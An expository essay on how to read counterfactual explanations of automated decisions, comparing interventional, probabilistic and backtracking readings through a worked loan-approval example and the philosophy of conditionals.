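# What "if the input had been different" means: interventional and probabilistic readings of counterfactual explanations of model decisions

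## Counterfactual explanations and the loan example

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a model's output would have been different had some stated thing been different. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." She learns one fact about how the model's output depends on its input, and nobody has to describe the inside of the model, which may hold millions of numbers.

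The sentence is a conditional, whose "if" part is called the antecedent and whose "then" part is called the consequent. In a counterfactual explanation the antecedent is false, because the applicant did not earn £45,000. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to 2014, when David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a model had labelled a website as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to tables of personal data. They intended the explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again.

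European law has since moved some way towards counterfactual explanations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns a telephone operator that refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In the Court's view, it could be appropriate for such a company to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

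A conditional with a false antecedent describes an imagined case, so somebody has to decide how that case differs from the real one. On an interventional reading, one sets the applicant's income directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. On a probabilistic reading, one supposes that the income was high and judges the probability of approval on that supposition. On a backtracking reading, one keeps the causal laws fixed and imagines earlier conditions that would have produced a higher income. These readings can give different answers about the same applicant and model.

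### The search for the nearest input

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turn this round: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output is the desired one. Among the inputs that would do, they want the one nearest to the person's actual input. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

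Here $x$ is the person's actual input, a row of numbers such as income and age, and $x'$ is a candidate for the altered row. The trained model is $f_w$, with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the person would have liked. The squared term measures how far the model's output on the candidate is from the target, and it is zero when the output is exactly $y'$. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the altered row and the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a miss counts relative to distance. Maximising over $\lambda$ makes the penalty for any remaining miss arbitrarily large, so the target works as a requirement and the search minimises the distance subject to it. In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough. They start from several random points because the search can get stuck, and the different stopping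 places can serve as a set of alternative explanations.

Everything now hangs on the distance. Their suggestion is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the features and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value of feature $k$ and the median value in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Summing absolute differences, where one might have squared them, favours answers that alter a few features and leave the others alone, and those are easier to put into a sentence.

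Wachter and colleagues' test on law students shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, and the search looked for inputs that would get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance (and race restricted to its two permitted codes), the search returned an exam score of 45.9 and a grade-point average of −1.6, which no student can have. With the weighted distance, the search for the same student and model left the grade-point average at 3.7 and returned an exam score of 32.4. Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis, but here closeness is between rows of numbers, and someone has to choose how to measure it.

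### What the antecedent changes

The distance treats features one at a time and doesn't account for the possibility that changing one might change another. Wachter and colleagues admit that their explanations use no causal model, and they equate this with "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They defend the choice on two grounds. First, one use of an explanation is to check the lender's file for mistakes, and errors in different fields can sensibly be treated as separate because a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't alter the savings figure. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience. They grant that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, might want a causal model.

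The defence is good for auditing a file but much weaker for advice about what to do next, where the applicant has to change her life and the form changes as a result. In the same paper, Wachter and colleagues describe explanations that change several variables as possible futures brought about by changes in the person's circumstances, and they suggest combining a change in income with a change in career to make the imagined case realistic. Their search uses only the model, so it cannot support this claim about the person.

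The "if" part of a counterfactual explanation may concern the value that the model receives or the person's circumstances. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use one symbol for the person's true feature and another for the number plugged into the algorithm. The two values are ordinarily equal, but a hypothetical change to the input need not change the true feature, and then the causal relations among the true features have no bearing on the result. On this view, Wachter and colleagues conceded more than they had to, because a question about the model's behaviour alone needs no assumption about how income and savings are connected in the world.

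A question about a person's circumstances does need a causal model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that counterfactual approaches ignore how a change in one feature may cause a change in another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) applies this point to recourse, the task of advising people how to reverse a decision: an action changes the feature acted on and also the features it affects. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give an example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. A lender grants a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1, and an applicant has income 1 and spending 0.5. If the income field is raised by 0.5 and the spending field is left unchanged, the model approves the loan. But if people who earn more also spend more, by an amount $\alpha$ for each extra unit of income, the applicant has to raise her income by $1/(2(1-\alpha))$. This is a full unit when $\alpha$ is one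 half, and no raise is enough when $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

The law-school experiment contains a starker case. For one student coded as black in the data, the search found that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. The search changed only the exam score and a single digit in the race field. The result is informative about the model, and Wachter and colleagues rightly take it to reveal that the prediction depends on race. It would be a different claim if read as a statement about the student's life, because a person of another race might well have had different schooling and different grades, and the search left the grades unchanged.

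An antecedent can also concern the model's internal state. A neural network computes its output through many intermediate values, called activations, which are the values of its internal units for a given input. One can ask what the output would have been if one activation had been different and the applicant and her form had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues deliberately explain how a decision depends on external facts, and they contrast this with attempts to convey the algorithm's internal state. Researchers who study the internals of networks routinely make counterfactual claims about activations.

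### Complete and partial antecedents

The bank's sentence is also ambiguous because it leaves unstated whether the applicant's other features stay the same. Wachter and colleagues include this condition when they define a counterfactual explanation: all other variables stay constant. The antecedent is then complete, meaning that it fixes the model's whole input, and anyone can run the model on that input to get the answer. Their example omits the condition. "If your income had been £45,000" fixes only one feature, so it is a partial antecedent. A reader may assume that all else stays the same, but that assumption is not part of the sentence's wording.

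Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define two standards for a partial change. A change is weakly valid if putting the new values into the person's actual input, and keeping the rest, changes the decision. It is strongly valid if every possible input containing the new values gets a decision different from the original one. Their toy model chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and her favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing "reading" to "skiing" makes it pick the mountain, so the change is weakly valid. The change is not strongly valid, because on a mild day the model picks the cinema for a friend who likes skiing.

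*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses an intermediate standard that sorts the features into those that change, those that must keep their actual values, and those that can vary freely without affecting the new output. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the third is 1, or if the first two are both 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Changing the third feature to 1 guarantees the new output whatever the values of the other two. Changing the second to 1 guarantees it only if the first stays at 1, so an explanation that names only the second feature is incomplete.

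### Ana's application

Take a lender whose model looks at two features. Income $I$ and savings $S$ are each either low (0) or high (1), and the model approves an application only if both are high. Half of all applicants have high income. Savings go with income: the conditional probability of high savings given high income, $P(S=1\mid I=1)$, is 0.8, and $P(S=1\mid I=0)$ is 0.1. A conditional probability $P(A\mid B)$ is the probability that $A$ and $B$ both hold divided by the probability that $B$ holds. In a population it is simply the share of $A$ among the members who are $B$, so eight in ten high-income applicants have high savings. The whole population then looks like this:

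| Income $I$ | Savings $S$ | Share of applicants | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | refuse |

Ana has low income and low savings, and the model rejects her loan application. The test sentence is "had Ana's income been high, she would have been approved". Its antecedent is partial because it specifies her income but not her savings.

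The table shows which features occur together but not why. Explaining why requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from background variables. Background variables are everything about a person that affects the outcome but isn't modelled as a separate variable. Plečko and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, add a probability distribution over them. Once the background variables have their values, the equations determine every other variable, so the chance in the model comes entirely from not knowing those values.

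Two such models fit Ana's lender. Both use the same two background variables: a fair coin $C$, which lands 0 or 1, and a number $U$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the coin.

In structure A, income affects savings. The coin settles income, and a person with high income can put more money aside:

- $I = C$
- $S = 1$ if $U < 0.8$ when $I = 1$, or if $U < 0.1$ when $I = 0$; otherwise $S = 0$

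In structure B, income has no effect on savings. A third variable, occupation $O$, determines income and separately affects savings. For example, better-paid jobs might come with a workplace savings scheme.

- $O = C$
- $I = O$
- $S = 1$ if $U < 0.8$ when $O = 1$, or if $U < 0.1$ when $O = 0$; otherwise $S = 0$

The lender's model is the same in both structures and does not use occupation as an input. Both structures produce exactly the table above. In structure A, high-income people have high savings whenever $U$ is below 0.8, which has probability 0.8. In structure B, the threshold depends on occupation, but occupation and income always coincide, so the shares are the same. The lender could not determine which structure is right from any number of loan files. Recording everyone's occupation would not help, because that column would duplicate the income column.

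An experiment could, in principle, distinguish structures A and B by giving randomly chosen people a higher income without changing their jobs and checking whether their savings respond. A lender who has only past loan files cannot tell them apart. For some causal models, even experiments are not enough. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, present two structural causal models that match on all observations and all experimental results but give different counterfactuals for the same individual. Both are consistent with a person whose three features are (1, 0, 0). If the first feature had been 0, the third would have been 0 under one model and $K$, the top of its range, under the other.

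Ana's sentence also raises a distinction unrelated to causes, between whether a conditional is true and how acceptable it is, meaning the degree to which a person may reasonably assert it. The two seldom differ much for ordinary statements of fact, but they can for counterfactuals. Suppose that Ben did not enter a raffle with a thousand tickets and a single prize. "Had Ben bought a ticket, he would have lost" is a reasonable thing to say, since 999 of the thousand tickets lose. Whether it is true is much less clear, because he never bought one and perhaps nothing settles which ticket it would have been. Lewis's theory addresses truth. As Shmueli and colleagues summarise it, the conditional is true if the consequent holds in the closest possible world where the antecedent does. An account of acceptability instead gives a degree between 0 and 1. Ana's own value of $U$ is a definite number that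 nobody has recorded, so whether her sentence is true and how confidently the lender may assert it can be different questions, even for people who agree on which structure is right.

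## The interventional reading: set the variable and recompute

Suppose somebody did know Ana's value of $U$, and also knew which structure was the right one. On the interventional reading, that person could settle her sentence by calculation. The rule is Judea Pearl's, and it needs a structural causal model $M$ and a full setting $u$ of the background variables. To evaluate "had $X$ been $x$, $Y$ would have been $y$", one deletes the equation that ordinarily computes $X$, writes $X=x$ in its place, leaves the other equations and $u$ alone, and solves. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, write $M_x$ for the altered model and $Y_x(u)$ for the value of $Y$ that comes out of it. The sentence is true exactly when

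$$Y_x(u)=y$$

Take structure A, and say that Ana's $U$ is 0.5. Her income is low because her coin landed 0. Replace the equation $I=C$ with $I=1$ and keep $U$ at 0.5. Since 0.5 is below 0.8, her savings come out high, the lender's model approves her, and the sentence is true. If her $U$ were 0.9, her savings would stay low and the sentence would be false. In both cases the coin still shows 0, because nothing upstream of income moves. Pearl describes the antecedent, in a passage that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) quotes, as "a hypothetical modification of the equations in the model", and he wants that modification to disturb the mechanisms as little as possible. (A backtracking reading would keep $I=C$ and suppose that the coin had landed the other way.)

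### Three steps for an unknown background

Nobody has recorded Ana's $U$, so the lender has to work with probabilities. Pearl's procedure for this case, which *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) states as a theorem, has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence about the person to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for $X$ with $X=x$.
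3. Prediction: compute the probability of the consequent from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, put all three into one line. With $e$ for the evidence, it amounts to

$$P(Y_x=y\mid e)=\sum_u \mathbf{1}[Y_x(u)=y]\;P(u\mid e)$$

The bracketed term is 1 for each background setting in which the counterfactual is true and 0 for the rest. The sum is therefore the probability that the counterfactual is true, given what we know about the person.

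For Ana in structure A, the evidence is low income and low savings. Low income means that $C=0$. Low savings on a low income means that $U$ is at least 0.1, so after abduction $U$ is uniform between 0.1 and 1. The action step sets $I=1$, and savings are then high if $U$ is below 0.8. The probability that Ana would have been approved is therefore $(0.8-0.1)/(1-0.1) = 0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78.

In structure B, her low income implies that her occupation variable $O$ is 0. Setting $I=1$ leaves $O$ at 0, and savings depend on $O$. Her $U$ is at least 0.1, so her savings stay low whatever the exact value of $U$. The lender's model therefore refuses her, and the probability of approval is 0.

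*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes what the procedure computes if either step before the prediction is omitted. Without the action step, it yields an ordinary conditional probability. Without abduction, it predicts the effect of an intervention on people in general. If somebody gave every applicant a high income, the lender's model would approve 80% of them under structure A and 45% under structure B, the average of 80% for the half in the better occupation and 10% for the other half. Ana's own figure in structure B is 0, since the evidence already places her among the people whose savings the raise would not help. Galhotra and colleagues draw the same distinction using repayment periods. The chance of approval if all applicants had chosen 24 months is a different quantity from the chance among those whom the lender has already refused.

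### Changing the form and changing the applicant

So far the equations have described Ana's circumstances. We can also write equations for the computation after she submits her form. The background is then the contents of the form, each input field copies its own entry, and the output is $\hat Y=f(I,S)$, where $f$ is the lender's model. A model-level intervention replaces one of these copying equations, whereas a world-level intervention changes Ana's circumstances and lets the effects reach her other features.

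At the model level, no equation connects the income field to the savings field, so setting income to 1 leaves savings at 0. The model then computes $f(1,0)$, which is a refusal, and "Had Ana's income been high, she would have been approved" is therefore false. Reaching this result requires no probabilities and no choice between structures A and B. The antecedent was partial because it specified only income, and the intervention completed it by keeping savings at its actual value. The bank didn't say "all else staying the same", but here that condition follows from how the computation works.

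A complete antecedent makes things simpler still. It sets every field, $X_1=x'_1$ up to $X_n=x'_n$, so all the copying equations give way to constants. The one equation that survives is $\hat Y=f(X_1,\dots,X_n)$, and for every background $u$

$$\hat Y_{x'}(u)=f(x')$$

Nothing about the applicant appears on the right-hand side. If the model is deterministic, the sentence is true exactly when running the model on the new input gives the stated output. This holds for any input that the model accepts and returns an output for, even one that nobody could have, such as the law-school row with a grade-point average of −1.6. "Had the input been that row, the prediction would have been average" is true of that network, though it would be useless to the student.

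Shmueli and colleagues observe that researchers in causal inference modify the model when they form a counterfactual, while those who explain predictions modify the data. Both operations are interventions in Pearl's sense, but the equations describe different systems.

### What the loan files leave open

The world-level answers for Ana, 0.78 and 0, come from two structures that fit the lender's files equally well. The files therefore can't determine a single answer, even for somebody who is certain that income affects savings and that income is independent of the rest of the background.

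In Structure A, the same $U$ determines savings at both income levels, and anyone who would save on a low income would also save on a high one. Suppose instead that there are two independent draws, one for savings at each income level. Ana's low savings then give no information about whether she would save on a high income, and the answer is 0.8. Or suppose that a single $U$ again determines both, but a low-income person has high savings when $U$ is at least 0.9, and a high-income person has them when $U$ is below 0.8. People who save on a low income would then not save on a high one (perhaps they save out of worry). Ana does not save on her low income, so her $U$ is below 0.9, and the answer rises to $0.8/0.9$, about 0.89.

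These cases span the full range of possible answers. Let $q$ be the share of people who would have high savings at either income level. Ana is among the 90% of people who would not have high savings on a low income, and a share $0.8-q$ of all people would have high savings only on a high income. Her probability of approval is therefore $(0.8-q)/0.9$. Since only 10% of people would have high savings on a low income, $q$ lies between 0 and 0.1, and the probability lies between 0.78 and 0.89. An experiment that assigned incomes at random would not narrow this range, because 80% of the high-income group and 10% of the low-income group would have high savings whatever $q$ was.

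| What is set | Assumption about savings | Probability that Ana is approved |
|---|---|---|
| Income field on the form | none needed | 0 |
| Ana's income | structure A | 0.78 |
| Ana's income | income affects savings, two independent draws | 0.80 |
| Ana's income | income affects savings, no one saves at both levels | 0.89 |
| Ana's income | structure B | 0 |

If we also drop the assumption that income is independent of the rest of the background, the files are consistent with any answer. No file shows what a person with a low income would have saved on a high one. We could therefore assume that everyone in Ana's position would have high savings if they had a high income, which would make the answer 1 without changing any entry in the files.

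So the data and the classifier together do not determine the world-level answer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the background noise is modeled. The "78%" that a lender reports to Ana therefore depends on an assumption about how people save, as well as on the loan model.

### Advice that follows causal effects

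The world-level question is the one that matters to an applicant who wants to know what to do. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera built *Algorithmic Recourse* around it. Their applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank. The lender adds her salary to five times her balance and requires \$225,000, but her total is \$200,000. A search for nearby inputs finds that a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000 would be enough. But people in this example save 30% of their salary. Abduction gives the part of her balance that salary does not explain, which is \$25,000 less 30% of \$75,000, or \$2,500. If her salary is set to \$85,000, her balance becomes \$25,500 plus \$2,500, or \$28,000, and her total reaches \$225,000. She therefore needs a raise of \$10,000, rather than the \$25,000 given by the search for nearby inputs.

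The advice can also fail because the recommended change affects other variables, as it did when spending rose for Plečko and colleagues' applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give the example of a rice field. Planting 100 metres higher might improve the yield if all else stayed equal, but it also lowers the temperature by about a degree, so the yield may not improve.

Their formal result states when one can safely use a counterfactual explanation as an instruction. A person who changes only the features that the explanation mentions will, in general, end up with the described input only if those features have no effect on other features. The paper makes this a condition for guaranteeing the decision too, which is a little too strong, because side effects can help. The applicant who did get a salary of \$100,000 would get the loan and end up with a bigger balance than the explanation described.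 In structure B, income has no effect on savings, so changing Ana's income on the form gives the same answer as changing it in reality.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera propose searching over actions, where earlier methods searched over inputs. They run each candidate action through the three steps and keep the one that leads to approval with the least effort. They tried this on 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in a German credit dataset, using a causal model linking gender, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. For a man of 32, the recommendation under the older method was to wait six years. Under the new one, it was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across the 50 people, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one kind of classifier and 65% more with another.

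These percentages measure only the size of the gain, because Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that their method can never do worse than the older one if the causal model is right. They calculated the gain inside a causal model whose equations they had fitted by linear regression, and no borrower tried either piece of advice. They measured effort as the size of each change relative to the feature's range. They say the method's main limitation is that it relies on a true causal model, but reasonably add that older methods also make a causal assumption when they treat features as having no effect on each other.

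Sander Beckers (2022) extends the same loan example in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI), separating three possible meanings of "if your income had been higher". The first holds all other features at their actual values. The second sets income and lets everything else respond. The third holds some named features fixed and lets the rest respond, which includes the other two as special cases. Beckers proves that the three agree if no feature affects any other.

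In his view, telling the applicant about the smaller raise is not enough. She might hear that a salary of \$85,000 is enough, conclude that her savings don't matter, and spend some of them. So an explanation should also name the features that must keep behaving as they did. Here, her savings must continue to depend on her salary and initial deposit in the same way. Holding her savings fixed at \$25,000 would instead be another intervention, and it would undo the benefit of the raise.

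Beckers calls for causal explanations of this kind when the explanation has to guide action, but accepts purely associational measures for understanding or auditing the model itself. He concedes more than he needs to, because an auditor who changes one field and reruns the model is also intervening, on the computation, and needs no causal model of the applicant to do so.

### Whether the named features are causes

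If a counterfactual explanation reports the result of an intervention on the model, one might expect it to identify what caused the decision. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of explanation Beckers builds on, calls $X$ a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while the other variables are held fixed.

In the model that refused Ana, changing her income alone leaves the refusal in place, and so does changing her savings alone, so neither feature passes the test by itself. Changing both produces an approval, so if we treat the pair as a single variable, the pair is a cause and each feature is part of it. The same regrouping works for any explanation found by running the model, because changing its features together changes the output when the rest stay fixed. In this sense, a counterfactual explanation always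 identifies a genuine cause of the model's output, though that cause may combine many features.

The search may still leave out other causes. If a lender approves anyone with either a high income or high savings, and an applicant has neither, each feature is a cause of her refusal by Woodward's test. The search returns whichever change is nearer, and if it returns income, she never learns that high savings would also have got her approved. The choice of distance measure can make this worse. If a lender assigned an enormous distance to any change in the race field, its explanations would never mention race, even if changing that field alone would have reversed the decision. Filters that admit only changes a person can make are used with better intentions, but they have the same effect.

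An omitted cause is often harmless to someone who wants advice, because they need only one change that works, but it matters a great deal to someone who suspects discrimination. An explanation that leaves out race is no evidence that race played no part. A complete answer would require testing every group of features. Twenty yes-or-no features form 1,048,575 groups, and features with many possible values require far more tests.

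### The argument in premises

Beckers and *Algorithmic Recourse* between them supply most of a general case for the interventional reading. It runs roughly like this:

1. A counterfactual explanation should tell its reader what the decision depends on.
2. A decision depends on a feature only if setting that feature, and letting the consequences follow, would change the decision.
3. One can set each feature by itself, with the equations for the others intact.
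4. There is a fact about what would follow.
5. So "if the feature had been different" should mean "if someone had set it differently".

Premise 1 fits the uses that Wachter and colleagues had in mind, but "if" has other uses. Suppose a clerk suspects that a digit was misread and wonders what to expect if Ana's income turns out to have been high all along. The clerk would be learning Ana's income, not setting it. If the clerk had not yet seen her savings figure, learning that her income was high would make a high savings figure more likely too. Pearl's procedure also cannot prove that the bank's English sentence has an interventional meaning. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out, the three steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. This does not show that people who say or hear "if your income had been £45,000" have that definition in mind.

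The best support for premise 2 is another of Beckers's examples. People with more than a million in savings take out a safety deposit box at the bank, and all of them get loans. A model trained to predict the bank's decisions might learn that anyone with a box gets a loan. Although the association is perfect, advising a poor applicant to rent a box would be absurd, because the bank decides on income and savings. But the example depends on the bank and the learned model being different. If the bank let the learned model make its decisions, renting a box would work. "Had you had a box, you would have been approved" would then be true of the lender's model, and a good reason to complain about it. Premise 2 therefore holds, provided one specifies whether the decision is the bank's or the learned model's.

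Premise 3, that features can be changed one at a time, holds almost trivially at the model level because the fields are separate entries in a computer's memory. But the resulting input may make no sense. If a form records both an applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income, changing only the income field describes a person whose figures contradict each other. The model still returns an output, and the counterfactual about that output is still true or false, but it may not apply to any real applicant.

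At the world level, the premise often doesn't match what people do. *Algorithmic Recourse* itself gives two examples. Finding a better-paid job changes income and length of employment together. Someone who borrows from family to raise her bank balance still saves from her salary, so the loan adds to the usual cause of her balance rather than replacing it. One can model the first case by setting several variables at once, and the second by adding to the equation for her balance, which the standard procedure would replace. But the bank's sentence leaves unclear which of these changes it refers to.

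Ana's chance of approval depends on which variable is set. In structure B, a raise in her present job sets $I=1$, leaves her occupation unchanged, and gives her no chance of approval. A better-paid occupation sets $O=1$, which brings high income and also gives her high savings if her $U$ is below 0.8. Her chance of approval under this intervention is 0.78. Her income is high after either intervention, but under the standard rule "had your income been high" refers to the raise, because the rule alters only the equation for the variable mentioned in the antecedent. An applicant who hears the phrase may well be thinking of a new job.

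Premise 4 requires that something about Ana, her $U$, settles how she would have saved on a high income, whether or not the lender knows what it is. Structural causal models build this in. If her saving depended on chances that were never resolved, like the draw for the raffle ticket that Ben never bought, $U$ would have no value, known or unknown. The 0.78 could still measure how far one should expect her to be approved, but it would no longer be the probability that the sentence is true. A deterministic loan model run on a complete input avoids this difficulty, because its output for the new row is settled whether or not anyone computes it.

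## The Ramsey test and degrees of acceptability

One can judge a conditional by how strongly one expects the consequent when supposing the antecedent, without deciding whether anything makes the conditional true. This approach goes back to a 1929 footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He considers two people who are arguing about whether *q* will happen if *p* does, when neither knows whether *p* is true. He describes them as "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about *q* from there. In doing so, they fix their degrees of belief in *q* given *p*. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test.

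The footnote comes from a discussion of a man who doesn't eat a cake because he thinks it would give him a stomach ache. We think he is wrong. Afterwards, we agree with him on all the facts, including that he did not eat the cake and is not ill, but we still disagree about what would have happened if he had eaten it. Ramsey traced such disagreements to the general rules by which people form expectations, such as "anyone who eats a rotten cake will be ill".

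Sisti, in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, points out that later writers focused on the first part of the footnote and neglected the rest. Ramsey adds that if *p* turns out false, the degrees of belief in *q* given *p* become void, much as a bet is off when its condition fails. For someone already sure that *p* is false, the only question left is what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Most philosophers have taken the test to apply only when the antecedent is still open. Günther and Sisti (2022), in *Ramsey's conditionals*, argue that Ramsey meant to cover counterfactuals too. On their reading, one accepts a counterfactual when its consequent follows from the antecedent together with a general rule and some unstated facts. The cake example, which involves a counterfactual, supports them. But they concede that this inferential account and Ramsey's talk of degrees of belief do not fit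 together when the antecedent is certainly false.

### Adams's thesis

In work from 1965 onwards, the philosopher Ernest Adams made the degrees of belief precise by equating the acceptability of "if $A$, then $C$" with the conditional probability $P(C\mid A)$, which is the probability of both $A$ and $C$ divided by the probability of $A$.

Suppose a clerk at Ana's lender picks up an application without opening it. "If this applicant's income is high, the model will approve her" is acceptable to degree 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

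Logic textbooks often treat "if $A$, then $C$" as "either not $A$, or $C$". The probability of this either-or statement can differ from the conditional probability. For example, "either her income is low or the model approves her" is true of 90% of applicants, but that figure includes the half with low incomes, who have no bearing on how the model treats people with high incomes. The gap widens as the antecedent becomes less likely. In an example from Sisti, the antecedent has a probability of 0.04, the either-or statement 0.97, and the conditional probability is 0.25.

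Adams did not take the 0.8 to be the probability that the clerk's sentence is true. He held that conditionals express no proposition, and that the number measures how far one may assert them. (David Lewis later proved that, outside trivial cases, no proposition could have the conditional probability as its probability of truth.)

### Giving up a belief first

Once the clerk opens Ana's file and sees that her income is low, the clerk's $P(I=1)$ is 0, and Adams's formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero. A bank that offers a counterfactual explanation is usually in this position, since it knows the actual values that it asks the applicant to imagine being different.

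Belief revision theory, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors helped to found in the 1980s, starts from such cases. It usually treats beliefs as all-or-nothing. In Gärdenfors's version of the Ramsey test, one accepts "if $A$, then $C$" when the smallest change of belief needed to accept $A$ also requires accepting $C$. If one believes that $A$ is false, one first withdraws that belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains, and then adds $A$.

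Logic alone seldom determines which other beliefs to withdraw. Günther and Sisti ask us to suppose that Sally can jump four metres high. This conflicts with our beliefs about her weight, human strength and the Earth's gravity taken together, so we must give up at least one of them. We could suppose that Sally is stronger or that gravity is weaker. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how firmly a person holds them and giving up the less firmly held ones first. *Learning, Conditionals, Causation* (Günther 2018) uses a simpler ranking that puts general laws above particular facts.

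In Ana's case, the clerk believes that the model's rule is to approve only if both income and savings are high, that her income was low, and that her savings were low. The clerk keeps the rule because it has priority. To suppose that her income was high, the clerk has to give up the belief that it was low. The clerk can still believe that her savings were low, because high income and low savings are compatible, and one applicant in ten has both. If the smallest change is the one that keeps every belief it consistently can, the clerk concludes that the model would still have refused her. But a clerk who believed that her savings were low only because her income was low might reasonably give up both beliefs.

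### "If he didn't" and "if he hadn't"

Some facts that we keep when we wonder what happened have to go when we ask what would have happened. The usual illustration is a pair of sentences about Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have.

Almost everybody accepts the first sentence, because Kennedy was certainly killed. Most people reject the second, which suggests a back-up assassin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a case in which the two differ in truth. Oswald was innocent, and a lone fanatic killed Kennedy for private reasons. Someone else did kill Kennedy, but it does not follow that anyone else would have if Oswald hadn't.

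Sisti quotes a similar pair of conditionals from Ramsey. A committee has passed a motion unanimously. If a certain man was there, he must have voted for it, but if he had been there, he would have voted against it. We base the first judgement on the recorded result, but for the second we ignore that result and rely on the man's character.

The same contrast arises at the lender. Suppose the clerk knows that the model refused Ana but has not yet opened her file. The clerk can be certain that "if her income was high, her savings were low", because the model refuses a high-income applicant only when her savings are low. The clerk then opens the file, sees the low income, and wonders whether her savings would have been low if her income had been high. The refusal is no longer a reason to say yes, because the model might not have refused her if her income had been different. Among high-income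 applicants in general, only 20% have low savings.

### Going back to an earlier standpoint

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed judging counterfactuals by earlier chances. Before the antecedent turned out false, it still had some chance of being true, so a conditional chance was available. We may not know now what that chance was, in which case we average over the possibilities:

$$\sum_i P(h_i)\,\mathrm{ch}_i(C\mid A)$$

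Each $h_i$ is a hypothesis about the earlier chances, $\mathrm{ch}_i(C\mid A)$ is the chance of $C$ given $A$ under that hypothesis, and $P(h_i)$ is our present confidence in that hypothesis. We can use these conditional chances even if we are now certain that $A$ is false, because they are chances at an earlier time.

In *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Dorothy Edgington (2008) builds a general theory on a similar idea. On her account, a counterfactual expresses how likely it *was* that the consequent would come about, given that the antecedent did. This explains the Oswald pair without giving "if" two meanings. We are now confident that someone else killed Kennedy, supposing Oswald didn't, but we think it was unlikely in 1963 that anyone else would kill him if Oswald didn't.

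The chance at an earlier time is not enough, as an example from Edgington shows. Her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane, she would be halfway to Paris. He has heard on the radio that it crashed, and replies that she would be dead. Her presence would not have affected the crash. The mechanic seems to be right, even though the crash was very unlikely when she set out. Edgington therefore uses the chance at a time when the antecedent was still possible, but includes later facts that bear on the consequent and are causally independent of the antecedent.

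### Which of Ana's facts survive

Now apply this to "had Ana's income been high, she would have been approved". Suppose first that the clerk withdraws both her income and her savings and goes back to the general run of applicants. Then

$$P(\text{approve}\mid I=1)=\frac{0.40}{0.50}=0.8$$

If the clerk withdraws only her income and keeps her low savings, the answer is

$$P(\text{approve}\mid I=1,\,S=0)=\frac{0}{0.10}=0$$

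Both calculations follow Ramsey's instruction to suppose the antecedent and see what to expect. They differ in which facts they keep under that supposition, and Ramsey's instruction does not specify which to keep.

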